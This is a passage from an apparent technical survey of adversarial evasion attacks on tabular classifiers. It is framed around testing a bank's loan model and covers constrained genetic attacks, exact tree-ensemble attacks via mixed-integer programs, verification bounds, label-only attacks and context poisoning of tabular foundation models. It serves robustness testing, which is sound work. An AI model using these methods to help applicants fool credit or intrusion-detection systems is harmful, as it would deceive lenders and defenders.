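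MOEVA searches with a genetic algorithm, as some attacks on text do, so it needs no gradient. It scores each record on the model's confidence in the original class, the distance from the original record, and the total penalty for broken rules. Simonetto and colleagues' Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first because it is faster, then MOEVA, which is more effective. Djilani and colleagues report that the combination can be up to five times faster than MOEVA alone. On tree ensembles, only the MOEVA step applies.

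A2PM, the Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method, learns its limits from data. For each class, it records the interval that each numeric column covers and the combinations of categories that occur together. It changes numbers only within those intervals and categories only to recorded combinations, so the tester doesn't have to list every valid combination. But separate intervals can't express an equation, so the tester would still have to write the twelve-times rule by hand.

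### What the attacks achieve

TabularBench, a benchmark Simonetto and colleagues built around CAA, supplies datasets with their rules already written. Djilani and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Simonetto's, used three of them: LCLD, with 28 columns of credit data and 9 rules; URL, with 63 columns about web addresses and 14 rules; and WIDS, with 186 columns about intensive-care patients and 31 rules. They attacked nine models with a distance limit of 0.5 and measured the percentage of positive-class records that each model classified correctly. The table gives this percentage before and after CAA for six of the models. STG and TabTransformer are neural networks for tables.

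| Model | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| TabTransformer | 70.2 → 5.6 | 93.6 → 8.3 | 75.5 → 46.0 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

The XGBoost row matters most to the bank. Valid changes to credit records cut this gradient-boosted model's score from 67.9% to 10.3%, so the rules alone gave it little protection. Attacks that use the structure of the trees might lower the score further.

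Testing with gradients alone can make a model look much more robust than it is. On URL, TabICL still scored 82.9% after CAPGD but only 20.2% after the full CAA. Even the lower score may overstate its robustness, because CAA defaults to 100 rounds of evolutionary search, and going from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved the scores of both TabPFNv2 and TabICL on URL. Raising the distance limit from 0.5 to 1.0 made little difference except on WIDS.

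However, a model that put every record in the positive class would score 100% on this measure. After adversarial training, STG scored 81.5% on LCLD under attack, higher than the ordinary STG scored with no attack. Perhaps the retrained model puts more records in the positive class. A bank comparing models this way should also check how well they classify records in the other class.

In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) tested more datasets without such rules. They ran five attacks first developed for images on four models and eleven datasets. They measured success rate, the size of the change, the number of columns changed, whether the result was an outlier, and how much the attack changed columns that normally vary little. They judged DeepFool the best compromise between success and subtlety. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent succeeded often, but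 on the Adult dataset nearly all their altered records were outliers, compared with 20–46% for DeepFool, depending on the model.

None of these measures tests whether a record is possible. The Adult dataset has eight categorical features, encoded as 99 one-hot columns. In a valid record, each feature has exactly one column turned on, so changing a feature changes two columns. Changing all eight features therefore changes only 16 columns, about 16%. Projected gradient descent changed about half of the columns, according to He and colleagues, who treat this as a special ability to handle categorical features. For the average to reach half, at least 40% of the records must have broken the one-hot rule. The likely cause is the attack's random starting point, which shifts every column slightly at once. When the model was a neural network, the other four attacks mostly left the categorical features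 unchanged, so they missed changes that a real applicant could make, such as a different job type.

The success rates reported by He and colleagues also need careful reading, because their formula counts every wrong answer after the attack, including records the model already had wrong. On the Higgs dataset, logistic regression was only 63.7% accurate before the attack, so an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of 36.3%.

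### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN and TabICL are tabular foundation models, which their developers train in advance on many tables. To classify a record, a user gives the model that record and a set of labelled examples, called the context. The model needs no further training, which would make it attractive to a bank with few past loans.

In Djilani and colleagues' tests, foundation models were about as easy to fool as XGBoost. They did slightly better than XGBoost on URL and slightly worse on WIDS, and STG did much better than both. Changing the examples in the context to adversarial ones, with their correct labels, raised one foundation model's score under attack on LCLD from 9.9% to 41.2% without retraining.

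They also make convenient surrogates, since an attacker needs only some labelled records to build one. On WIDS, records altered to fool TabICL cut XGBoost's score from 80.4% to 56.7%, though attacking XGBoost directly cut it much further. A conventional neural network could be a better surrogate. On LCLD, examples made to fool one called VIME cut XGBoost's score to 10.2%, as low as the direct attack did.

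Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on network traffic, using a neural network as the surrogate for each model. Their only validity rule was that each column stay within its observed range. The attack beat random noise of the same size in most settings. Random noise is a sensible control, because a model that fails under it is fragile in general, and its failure under attack would be weak evidence that the attack is effective. Since every column could change freely within its range, they describe the result as a weakness in the model and don't claim that the altered records could be real traffic.

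An attacker can also target the context. Nassiri and colleagues planted a pattern in 10 of 2,000 context rows and labelled those rows harmless. TabPFN-2.5 then classified malicious traffic carrying the same pattern as harmless 95.9% of the time, and TabICL did so 99.7% of the time. The pattern set some columns to ten standard deviations above average, which a range check might catch. An attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context did not systematically reduce accuracy, even when choosing 20% of them.

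*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers 49 datasets and finds that TabPFN had a higher average score than XGBoost under all eight manipulations tested. However, TabPFN already led by 0.854 to 0.828 without manipulation, and its lead shrank under five of the eight. Some of the manipulations corrupt the context but not the record being classified, so the comparison provides little evidence about evasion by a loan applicant.

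### Where the rules come from

A bank's database schema supplies types, ranges and lists of permitted categories. It doesn't include the rules that a default stays on a credit file or that the count of earlier applications can only rise. Loan officers know those rules and which documents the bank checks.

Software can also mine rules from past records by looking for combinations that never occur. CaFA does this, but Djilani and colleagues found it impractical on their datasets because there were too many constraints. Mining can also produce false rules and miss true ones. If no homeowner under 23 happens to appear in the bank's records, the software may produce a rule that forbids one. A single mistyped salary can make it discard the twelve-times rule.

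A missing rule makes the model look more vulnerable to attack than it is. Our applicant got a score of 0.6 by claiming to own her home, and her record satisfied every rule in the table. But the record still listed 98% of her rent as paid on time, and a homeowner pays no rent. If the bank's software enters 0% for owners, her score is −0.38 and the bank refuses her.

Imposing a rule that the bank's system doesn't enforce can hide a weakness. The twelve-times rule is correct if the bank's software calculates annual income from monthly income. If the form asks for both and nobody compares them, the applicant can declare 4,000 pounds a month and leave her annual income at 36,000. Her score then reaches 0 and the bank approves her, but a tester who had imposed the rule would not have tried this combination.

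Missing rules are easier to find than unnecessary ones. Someone who reads the records from successful attacks will notice a homeowner with a rent history, but an unnecessary rule only makes attacks fail. To find unnecessary rules, the tester can check genuine applications against the rules and loosen any rule that rejects one. The tester can also remove one rule at a time and repeat the attack. If the success rate jumps, the tester should find out what in the bank's process enforces that rule, and drop the rule if nothing does.

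## Attacking tree ensembles through their structure

The genetic search that fooled XGBoost in Djilani and colleagues' tests used only the model's outputs. A tester who has the model file can also read every threshold in every tree, and so knows exactly where the output can change. This makes it much faster to find small input changes that fool the model, and sometimes lets the tester prove that no smaller change would work.

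### Boxes instead of slopes

Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box made up of one interval for each feature. A leaf might cover debt ratios up to 0.45 combined with two to five years in the job. Every applicant inside the box gets the same output, so the gradient there is zero. The tester instead needs the distance to the nearest box with a different answer.

*ART decision tree classifier attack*, a notebook that accompanies the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, works through a tree that reads four numbers. If the first number is below 3, the tree goes to a branch whose leaves are all class C1 or C2. Otherwise it looks at the second number, and any value above 2 gives class C3. If the second number is 2 or less, the tree looks at the third, where a value below 1 gives C1 and anything else gives C3. (The notebook's diagram has this side of the tree in mirror image, which would give the opposite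 classes, but its text and numbers fit the order described here.)

The input [4, 4, 1, 1] reaches C3 because its second number is above 2. The attack steps up one node, to the test on the second number, and searches the other branch for a leaf with a different class. It finds the C1 leaf, which needs a second number of at most 2 and a third below 1. Changing only those two values gives [4, 1.9, 0.9, 1], which the tree classifies as C1.

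The attack moves values past each threshold by a configurable amount, 0.001 by default. In a column of whole numbers, this can change a count of 2 children to 1.499, so the tester still needs the validity rules.

The attack found a leaf that is nearby in the tree, but another leaf can be reached with a smaller change to the input. Lowering the first value from 4 to 2.9, a change of 1.1, moves the input into the branch with no C3 leaves. The notebook's attack changes one value by 2.1 and another by 0.1.

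To find the smallest change that alters a tree's prediction, the tester can measure the distance from the input to every leaf with a different class and take the minimum. For each feature, the gap is zero if the input lies in the leaf's interval, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearer end. Under the maximum norm, the distance to the leaf is the largest of these gaps. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this method gives the exact answer for a single tree in time proportional to the number of nodes.

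### Why several trees are harder

Suppose three trees have one split each. The first votes yes if $x_1 > 3$, the second if $x_1 > 5$ and the third if $x_2 > 2$, and the majority decides. The input (2, 1) gets three no votes.

The attacker needs two yes votes. Raising $x_1$ to just above 5 changes it by just over 3 and wins both votes that depend on it. Raising $x_1$ to just above 3 and $x_2$ to just above 2 also wins two votes, and neither value changes by much more than 1. The second attack is about a third the size of the first under the maximum norm, but the first is smaller if size is measured by the number of features changed.

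Changing any one tree's vote leaves the decision unchanged, so the tester has to consider combinations of leaves. Three trees with two leaves each have eight combinations, of which six are possible, because $x_1$ can't be above 5 without also being above 3. With 300 trees of 256 leaves each, there are about $10^{722}$ combinations. Most are impossible, but far too many remain to check one by one.

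### The exact method

In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) turn the search into a mixed-integer linear program: a problem of minimising a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities, where some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for such problems.

The program has a variable $p$ for each distinct split, equal to 1 if the altered input is below the split's threshold and 0 if it isn't. It also has a variable $l_i$ between 0 and 1 for each leaf, and a variable $b$ for the size of the change under the maximum norm. The constraints are as follows.

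- For thresholds on the same feature, in rising order, $p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \ldots \leq p_K$. An input below 3 must also be below 5.
- In each tree, the leaf variables add up to 1.
- At each split, with $T$ the leaves on the "below" side and $N$ the leaves on the other,

$$\sum_{i \in T} l_i \;\leq\; p \;\leq\; 1 - \sum_{i \in N} l_i.$$

- If the original score is negative, the new score must satisfy $\sum_i v_i l_i \geq 0$, where $v_i$ is the output of leaf $i$.
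- For each feature, the distance to the interval that its $p$ variables select is at most $b$.

The inequality at the split forces every leaf on the far side to zero when $p$ is 1, and every leaf on the near side to zero when $p$ is 0. Repeating this down the tree leaves exactly one leaf with the value 1.

The three voting trees are simple enough to write out in full. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ stand for "$x_1$ is at most 3", "$x_1$ is at most 5" and "$x_2$ is at most 2". Each tree has only two leaves, so the leaf variables drop out, and the program is

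$$\min b \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_1 \leq p_2, \quad p_1 + p_2 + p_3 \leq 1,$$

$$(1 - p_1) + 2(1 - p_2) \leq b, \qquad 1 - p_3 \leq b.$$

The second constraint allows at most one vote for no. Setting only $p_2$ to 1 gives $b = 1$, the attack that moves both features. Setting only $p_3$ to 1 gives $b = 3$, the attack that moves $x_1$ alone. The true change is slightly larger than $b$ because the input has to cross the thresholds.

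A solver fixes some of the $p$ variables, calculates the best result still possible with those values, and discards that branch if the result can't beat the best attack found so far. When no branches are left, the solver has proved that no smaller change works.

The program grows only in proportion to the model, but solving it can take exponential time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete by encoding 3-SAT, a well-known hard puzzle, as a tree ensemble. The puzzle is to determine whether any assignment of yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which holds if at least one of three variables has a specified value. For 13 conditions, they build 13 trees, each of which outputs 1 if its condition holds and −13 if it fails. A single failure makes the total negative, so finding an input with a positive total solves the puzzle. No known method is fast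 on every such ensemble, though ensembles trained on real data may be easier.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They solved the program for 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4 and for a random forest of 80 deeper trees. Both had error rates of 0.25% or less, yet smaller changes could fool them than any other type of model tested, including logistic regression. They also hardened a version of the boosted model by training it on images altered by attacks that change at most 28 pixels. The solver had not finished on this version after a day, so they reported the best attack found in an hour, and smaller ones may exist. Hardening made the model more robust when they counted changed pixels, but less robust under the other three norms they tried.

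The program can also include some validity rules. It can enforce the one-hot rule for the three home columns in the loan record by requiring exactly two of their values to be below 0.5. The twelve-times rule for income is harder to include because the $p$ variables record only which interval a value falls in, so the tester would need to add variables for the incomes themselves.

### Faster attacks and lower bounds

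*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) gives up the guarantee for speed. The attack starts from an input that already fools the model and records which leaf it reaches in each tree. It then changes one tree's leaf at a time, and keeps a change if the new combination of leaves is possible, still fools the model and lies closer to the input being attacked.

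Suppose the attack starts at (6, 3), where all three trees vote yes. Switching the second tree to no leaves two yes votes, and the closest input with those votes is just above (3, 2), which is the best possible attack. If it instead starts at (6, 1), where only the first two trees vote yes, it gets stuck. The first tree can't switch while $x_1$ is above 5, switching the second loses the majority, and switching the third doesn't bring the input any closer. The attack would report a change of just over 3, three times the minimum. To reduce this risk, Zhang and colleagues use 20 random starting points and add occasional random moves.

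Any successful attack gives an upper limit on the smallest change. Chen and colleagues calculate a lower limit, a size below which no attack can succeed. They keep every leaf whose box overlaps the permitted changes, and link two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A set with one leaf from each tree, all linked to one another, is called a clique. If every two intervals in a set overlap, they all share a point, so every such clique corresponds to a real input. If no clique has a total score on the wrong side of the threshold, the model is safe within the permitted changes.

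Listing every clique is usually too slow, so Chen and colleagues first ignore the links and add up the reachable leaf values that most favour the attacker, one from each tree. This can only overstate what an attacker could achieve. Suppose $x_1$ is 2 and may change by 1.5. One tree votes yes above 3, another votes yes below 1, and a third always votes no. The first calculation counts two yes votes and can't rule out an attack. Combining the first two trees shows that no value is both above 3 and below 1, so at most one tree can vote yes and the decision is safe. The method combines trees in small groups, then combines the groups, and the tester can stop whenever the bound is good enough.

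Zhang and colleagues ran both methods and the exact method on ordinary gradient-boosted models. The table gives the time per input and the average size of the change, measured under the maximum norm with every feature rescaled to the range 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Features | Trees, depth | No attack below (Chen and colleagues) | Exact minimum (Kantchelian and colleagues) | Attack found (Zhang and colleagues) |
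|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 4, depth 6 | 0.220 in 0.002 s | 0.222 in 0.013 s | 0.235 in 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 8 | 20, depth 5 | 0.047 in 0.9 s | 0.056 in 0.08 s | 0.059 in 0.002 s |
| Forest cover | 54 | 160, depth 8 | 0.021 in 4.2 s | 0.028 in 10 min | 0.032 in 0.04 s |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 400, depth 8 | 0.011 in 9.4 s | 0.014 in 6 min | 0.029 in 0.24 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 28 | 300, depth 8 | 0.002 in 13 s | 0.004 in 52 min | 0.004 in 0.04 s |

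The attack's changes were within about 15% of the minimum on tabular data, but twice the minimum on digits. HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's labels, made changes more than eight times the minimum on digits. For the last three datasets, the exact method's averages come from 50 inputs and the attack's from 500, so those gaps are approximate. For the two smallest models, there is little reason to use any method other than the exact one.

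For larger models, the tester can run the fast attack and compute the lower bound on every record. Suppose the attack succeeds within the limit on 300 of 1,000 records, and the bound proves 620 others safe. The true success rate is then between 30% and 38%, and only the remaining 80 records need the exact solver.

Chen and colleagues also prove that for a fixed number of features $d$, solving the exact problem takes at most on the order of $(2Kn)^d$ steps, where $K$ is the number of trees and $n$ the number of leaves in each. This bound is of little practical use, because for 300 trees with 256 leaves each and the nine columns of the loan record, it is about $5 \times 10^{46}$ steps.

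### Testing thousands of records

An assessment usually covers thousands of records, and these methods start each search from scratch. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024), Cascioli, Devos and colleagues found that successful attacks on one model tend to change the same few features. In 10,000 attacks on each of two datasets, fewer than a tenth of the features changed in more than 5% of the attacks.

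They therefore attack a few hundred records first, tally which features change, and freeze the rest. Freezing features shrinks the trees. If a person's age stays at 55, the search can delete a split at age 50 along with everything on its younger side. An attack that works on the reduced trees also works on the full model, since the altered record never reaches the deleted parts. Failure on the reduced trees doesn't rule out an attack on the full model, because that attack might need one of the frozen features. The safer version of the method returns to the full model whenever the reduced search fails.

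Cascioli and colleagues tested this on ten datasets with 50-tree models, using the exact method and a faster heuristic called Veritas. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) introduced Veritas, which searches the same kind of leaf graph as Chen and colleagues but looks for the most confident wrong answer within a fixed limit instead of the nearest one. Searching only the reduced trees was nine times faster on average and succeeded on about 90% of the records where the full model had an attack. Searching the full model whenever that failed found the rest and was still four times faster on average. The selected features averaged 17% of the total, so a loan model with nine columns would gain little.

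Their timings also show how much the exact method slows down on larger models. On a subset of HIGGS, with 50 boosted trees of depth 6, the solver took 3.3 hours for 10,000 records, or about 1.2 seconds each. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it took 52 minutes for a single record with 300 trees of depth 8. The computers and data differed, and Cascioli and colleagues stopped any search after a minute, but these differences probably don't explain most of the gap. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) also reports that verification time grows exponentially with model size.

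That study found random forests about ten times slower to verify than boosted trees, and Cascioli and colleagues also found forests harder in most cases. For HIGGS, however, Zhang and colleagues reported 21 seconds for a forest and 52 minutes for boosted trees. Depth may partly explain the difference, since Cascioli and colleagues' forests were deeper than their boosted models, while Zhang and colleagues used the same depth for both. A bank should time the solver on a few of its own records before planning a full test.

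Most of these methods assume two classes, which suits a decision to approve or refuse. Chen and colleagues handle more classes by comparing them two at a time. Devos, Cascioli and Davis propose an approximate method designed for several classes in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (2024). *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) presents a symbolic method for a related problem, measuring how sensitive an ensemble is.

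### What a proof covers

An exact search can show whether an attack failed because the model is strong or because the attack is weak. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tests models that detect attacks in network traffic. With changes of up to 0.5, a score-based attack barely affected the tree models. The random forest still detected 99.8% of the altered attack traffic and XGBoost 99.3%. The researchers had expected the trees to do worse, so they ran Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method, which confirmed that the trees were robust to the permitted changes. A gradient attack with the same limit reduced detection by two neural networks to 22.0% and 82.4%.

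This is almost the reverse of the result on handwritten digits, where tree ensembles were the easiest models to fool. How robust a tree ensemble is therefore depends on the data, the trained model and the changes that the threat model permits. The exact search doesn't explain why these detectors resisted attack.

A proof can follow the bank's rules fairly closely, because Chen and colleagues' method accepts a separate interval for each feature. The tester can hold the credit file fixed and allow the number of earlier applications only to rise. A proof of safety still holds if the tester leaves out a rule that links two columns, because it then covers impossible records as well as possible ones. But if the search finds an attack, the tester has to check that the record obeys the omitted rule.

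Preprocessing causes more trouble. The proof applies to the feature vector, and the methods of Chen and Zhang rely on each split testing one feature. If the pipeline only rescales income, the tester can convert each threshold back to pounds. But a split on the debt ratio at 0.45 becomes a test of whether debt is at most 0.45 times income, which involves two amounts on the form, so the leaves are no longer boxes in terms of those amounts. A mixed-integer program could still express this condition with extra variables, but a step that looks up a job title in a table would need its own encoding.

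All these methods need every threshold and leaf value, so an assessor with only query access can't use them on the target. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) instead uses query attacks on random forests and XGBoost, which can find weaknesses but can't prove that none exist. A proof no longer holds once the bank retrains the model, because retraining changes the thresholds. The tester should also run each attack found by a solver on the deployed model, because the smallest successful change puts the input right at a threshold, where a rounding error can move it to the wrong side.

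### Support vector machines and nearest neighbours

Cascioli and colleagues observe that the best attacks generally exploit the properties of one type of model, so a tester needs a different method for each family. A linear support vector machine scores an input with a weighted sum, and the calculation for the two-feature loan model applies unchanged. The common non-linear version compares the input with selected training records $x_i$, called support vectors:

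$$s(x) = \sum_i a_i e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2} + c.$$

Training sets the weights $a_i$ and the constant $c$, while $\gamma$ controls how quickly a record's influence fades with distance. This score is smooth, so projected gradient descent works, although the gradient almost vanishes far from every support vector. In Kantchelian and colleagues' digit tests, this model seemed the hardest to fool. But they computed the exact smallest change that fools the trees, while for the support vector machine they had only the smallest change found by an attack, so the true minimum may be smaller.

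A nearest-neighbour model gives each input the class of the closest training record. Its output is constant over regions, as a tree's is, but the boundaries can run at any angle. To get an application approved, the attacker must bring it closer to some approved record $a$ than to every refused record $c$. The condition $\lVert x' - a \rVert^2 \leq \lVert x' - c \rVert^2$ simplifies to

$$2(c - a) \cdot x' \leq \lVert c \rVert^2 - \lVert a \rVert^2,$$

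which is linear in the altered input $x'$. A solver can find the nearest suitable input for each approved record in turn, and the smallest of these changes is the exact answer. If the model takes a vote among several neighbours, the tester has to consider combinations of training records, and their number grows quickly.

Zhang and colleagues tested a related attack on trees, developed by Yang and colleagues, that searches only regions containing training records. On the diabetes data, it took less than a thousandth of a second and found changes about twice the minimum size. On handwritten digits, its changes were about 70 times the minimum, probably because few training images lie close to any given image when each has 784 pixels.

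## Attacking any model through its predictions alone

An assessor who can only query the bank's model, without opening its file, can't search its thresholds or compute gradients from its weights. Several attacks need only the model's outputs. These are the most widely applicable attacks, because in principle they work equally well on a tree ensemble, a neural network or a set of hand-written rules. However, they need many queries, often thousands per record, and they make assumptions about the input that hold for images but often not for loan records.

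### Estimating the gradient from scores

ZOO, short for zeroth order optimization, measures the gradient instead of calculating it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, move one input number slightly up, then slightly down, and compare the results:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $e_i$ selects input number $i$, $h$ is the step size (0.0001 in the experiments), and $f$ measures how far the model's output is from what the attacker wants. The attack computes $f$ from the logarithms of the scores, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all its confidence and the raw scores of the others barely change.

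For the two-feature loan model, $f$ can be the score itself. The formula then gives a slope of −3 for the debt ratio, the same as the steps of 0.01 gave earlier.

Each slope takes two queries, so a full gradient for the nine-column loan record takes 18. A colour image 299 pixels across contains 268,203 numbers, so one gradient would take 536,406 queries. ZOO therefore updates only 128 numbers at a time. On large images, it also starts with a coarse 32-by-32 pattern of changes and enlarges it to fit the picture. For harder attacks, it later concentrates on the regions that have changed most. These shortcuts depend on neighbouring pixels behaving alike, which neighbouring loan columns don't, but a table with a few dozen columns doesn't need them.

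Even with the coarse pattern, Chen, Zhang and colleagues allowed about 384,000 queries per image when attacking a large image network. They fooled it on 88.9% of the images, with changes about three times as large as those of a white-box attack. Making the network label a bagel as a grand piano took about 3.9 million queries. They suggest the method could work on other kinds of classifier, but they tested it only on image networks.

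### One threshold

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a single rule and approves anyone whose debt ratio is at most 0.45. Our applicant's ratio is 0.5, and ZOO's step is too small to reach the threshold from there, so ZOO estimates a slope of zero, as it did earlier on the gradient-boosted model.

ZOO can detect a threshold only if it lies within 0.0001 of the applicant's value. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and the model has 50 thresholds on it, a randomly chosen value has at most a 1% chance of being close enough to one. When it is, the estimated slope is very large. For example, a jump of 0.1 in the score, divided by 0.0002, gives a slope of 500. Wider steps help, but a tester who can't see the thresholds has to guess the width.

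If the tester has one approved application, say with a ratio of 0.2, a label-only search can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the gap. After six queries, the threshold must lie between 0.4484 and 0.4531, and four more would narrow the gap to 0.0003. The flat stretches don't matter because the search always compares two points on opposite sides of the jump.

With many features, the tester also has to choose a direction to search in. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) turns that choice into an ordinary minimisation problem. It defines $g(\theta)$ as the distance from the original input to the first point in direction $\theta$ with a different label, then searches for the direction that makes $g$ smallest. Under the single rule, reducing only the debt ratio reaches the threshold at a distance of 0.05, while also raising the job feature by the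 same amount increases that distance to 0.071. Because the distance changes gradually as the direction turns, an attack can estimate the slope of $g$ even though the score has none.

Cheng and colleagues report finding adversarial examples for gradient-boosted trees within 30,000 queries. They describe $g$ as usually continuous, but it can jump on a tree. If the approving leaf also required the job feature to be at most 0.5, a slightly steeper direction could miss the leaf. The distance would then jump from 0.11 to infinity, unless that direction reached another approving leaf further out.

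### Walking along the boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first practical label-only attack on large image networks. The attack starts from an input that already gets the answer the attacker wants, however different it is from the original. For an image, this can be random noise, but random values in a loan record would be nonsense, so the bank's tester should start from a genuine approved application.

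Each round begins with a random sideways step that stays at the same distance from the original. If the model still predicts approval, the attack takes a small step towards the original and checks again. It discards any step that leads to a refusal. The attack also adjusts its step sizes as it goes, aiming for about half of the sideways steps to succeed.

The Boundary Attack's final changes were about as small as those of the best gradient attacks, but it needed an average of 1.2 million model calls per image across 20 images. DeepFool, which uses gradients, needed about 44 passes through the same network. The Boundary Attack needs far fewer calls if the tester stops as soon as the change is hard to see.

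The Boundary Attack discards the information in refusals. HopSkipJump, introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), uses both of the model's answers to estimate which way the boundary faces. Each round has three steps, which the two-feature loan model can illustrate.

1. **Find the boundary.** Starting from an approved application at (0.2, 0.4), a binary search towards the original at (0.5, 0.4) stops at about (0.433, 0.4). The distance from the original is 0.067.
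2. **Estimate a direction.** The attack makes small random changes $u_b$ around that point and records +1 for each approval and −1 for each refusal. It multiplies each change by its result and averages them:

$$\frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b.$$

Suppose the attack tries more debt (refused), less debt (approved), more time in the job (approved) and less time in the job (refused). The average is (−0.5, 0.5). The true direction is (−3, 2), so the estimate has the right signs but only roughly the right proportions.
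3. **Take a step.** Moving 0.067 in the estimated direction leads to (0.386, 0.447), which the bank approves. If the bank had refused, the attack would have halved the step and tried again.

The next binary search stops at (0.448, 0.422), which is 0.0565 from the original. The smallest possible change is 0.0555, so one round has closed most of the gap. The published attack tries 100 random changes in its first round and more in later ones, which gives better estimates. An applicant limited to three applications a year could not realistically complete even one such round.

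The table gives the median $\ell_2$ change that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured for three label-only attacks on 100 photographs. "Opt" is Cheng and colleagues' attack.

| Attack | After 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Opt | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

A tester who stopped the Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries would think this network much more robust than it is. The Opt attack performs better than the Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries but worse at 20,000.

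HopSkipJump's convergence proof assumes a smooth boundary, but a tree ensemble's boundary is made of flat walls that meet at corners. Along a single wall, the direction estimate should work well because the labels depend on only one feature and the random changes to the others average out. Near a corner, the estimate mixes the directions of two walls, and the attack can settle in a leaf that isn't the nearest. This may be why the attack's changes to digits were over eight times the minimum in Zhang and colleagues' tests on boosted trees. A later section describes worse failures on CatBoost.

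In *BOSH*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) try to keep attacks from getting stuck in poor local optima. Their method runs a label-only attack from many starting points, drops the less promising ones early and uses Bayesian optimization to choose new ones. They report that it gets better results than repeated random starts while using about a tenth of the queries, and they list boosted trees among the possible targets.

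### What these attacks assume about the input

HopSkipJump's binary search blends two records. If $x$ is the original and $x'$ an approved record, it tries

$$\alpha x + (1 - \alpha) x'$$

for different values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This makes sense for pixels and debt ratios, but not for categories.

The nine-column loan record of the applicant who rents has a score of −0.4. Suppose the approved record differs only in that she claims to own her home, which raises the score to 0.6. The home columns are (1, 0, 0) for renting and (0, 1, 0) for owning, so an even blend gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which the linear model scores at 0.1 and approves. The search continues to (0.6, 0.4, 0), where the score is exactly 0, and reports a successful attack, even though a home cannot be 60% rented and 40% owned in this encoding. The reported $\ell_2$ change is 0.57, but the only real change available, from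 renting to owning, measures 1.41.

A tree might treat the same blend differently. If it checks whether each home column is above 0.5, it treats the even blend as an applicant who doesn't rent, own or live with family. No such applicant appeared in the training data, so we can learn little about real applicants from the tree's answer.

The tester can round each blend to the nearest valid category before querying the model. This prevents impossible records, but most small changes then have no effect, so they provide little information for estimating the direction. The same problem occurs when preprocessing rounds the input.

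These attacks also need a meaningful measure of the distance between inputs. Even with rescaled columns, a change of 5% of the income range counts the same as a change of 5% of the range for defaults, though one may matter more than the other. The blending formula requires both inputs to have the same length, so there is no obvious way to average a 40-word letter and a 55-word one, or two program files of different sizes.

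Finally, the model has to give the same answer each time it gets the same input. Suppose the bank adds random noise of up to 0.01 to each score. ZOO divides the difference between two scores by 0.0002, so the noise can shift its estimated slope by 100 when the true slope is −3. Brendel and colleagues expect label-only attacks to cope better with randomness. They probably do when the score is far from the threshold, but one wrong answer can send a binary search permanently into the wrong half.

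On the live loan system, querying can change the score. The nine-column record includes the number of earlier applications to the bank, with a weight of −1 over a range of 0 to 20. Each application therefore lowers the next score by 0.05, and after ten queries the applicant needs an extra 0.5 to return to her original score. A tester working on a copy of the model would miss this unless the test updates the count after every query.

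### Searching without averages

An evolutionary search keeps a population of records, changes some of them at random, combines pairs by copying each value whole from one parent or the other, and keeps the best. Because values are copied rather than blended, combining a renter's record with a homeowner's produces either a renter or a homeowner, not a mix of the two. The genetic attacks on text and tables in earlier sections work this way.

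*Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets* (Gressel, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on credit data that takes replacement values from real records. Each value is therefore possible, but the attack could still combine them into an impossible record, such as a homeowner with a perfect rent history, so the tester has to keep the validity check.

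The search can use the model's scores to select records that are closer to approval, but if the model returns only labels, the search has no way to rank the refused records. The tester can instead start from approved applications and select those closest to the original. This makes the search a version of the Boundary Attack that uses permitted edits instead of random steps.

Bayesian optimization is suited to cases where the tester can make only a few queries. It fits a statistical model to the inputs tried so far and their results, predicts the result and its uncertainty for untried inputs, then picks the input most worth testing next. To use it on loan records, the tester has to define how similar two records are, for instance by counting the columns on which they agree. *BOSH* deals with models whose output jumps, not with inputs made up of categories, so it isn't evidence that this approach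 works on such records.

### FIGA and its 94% success rate

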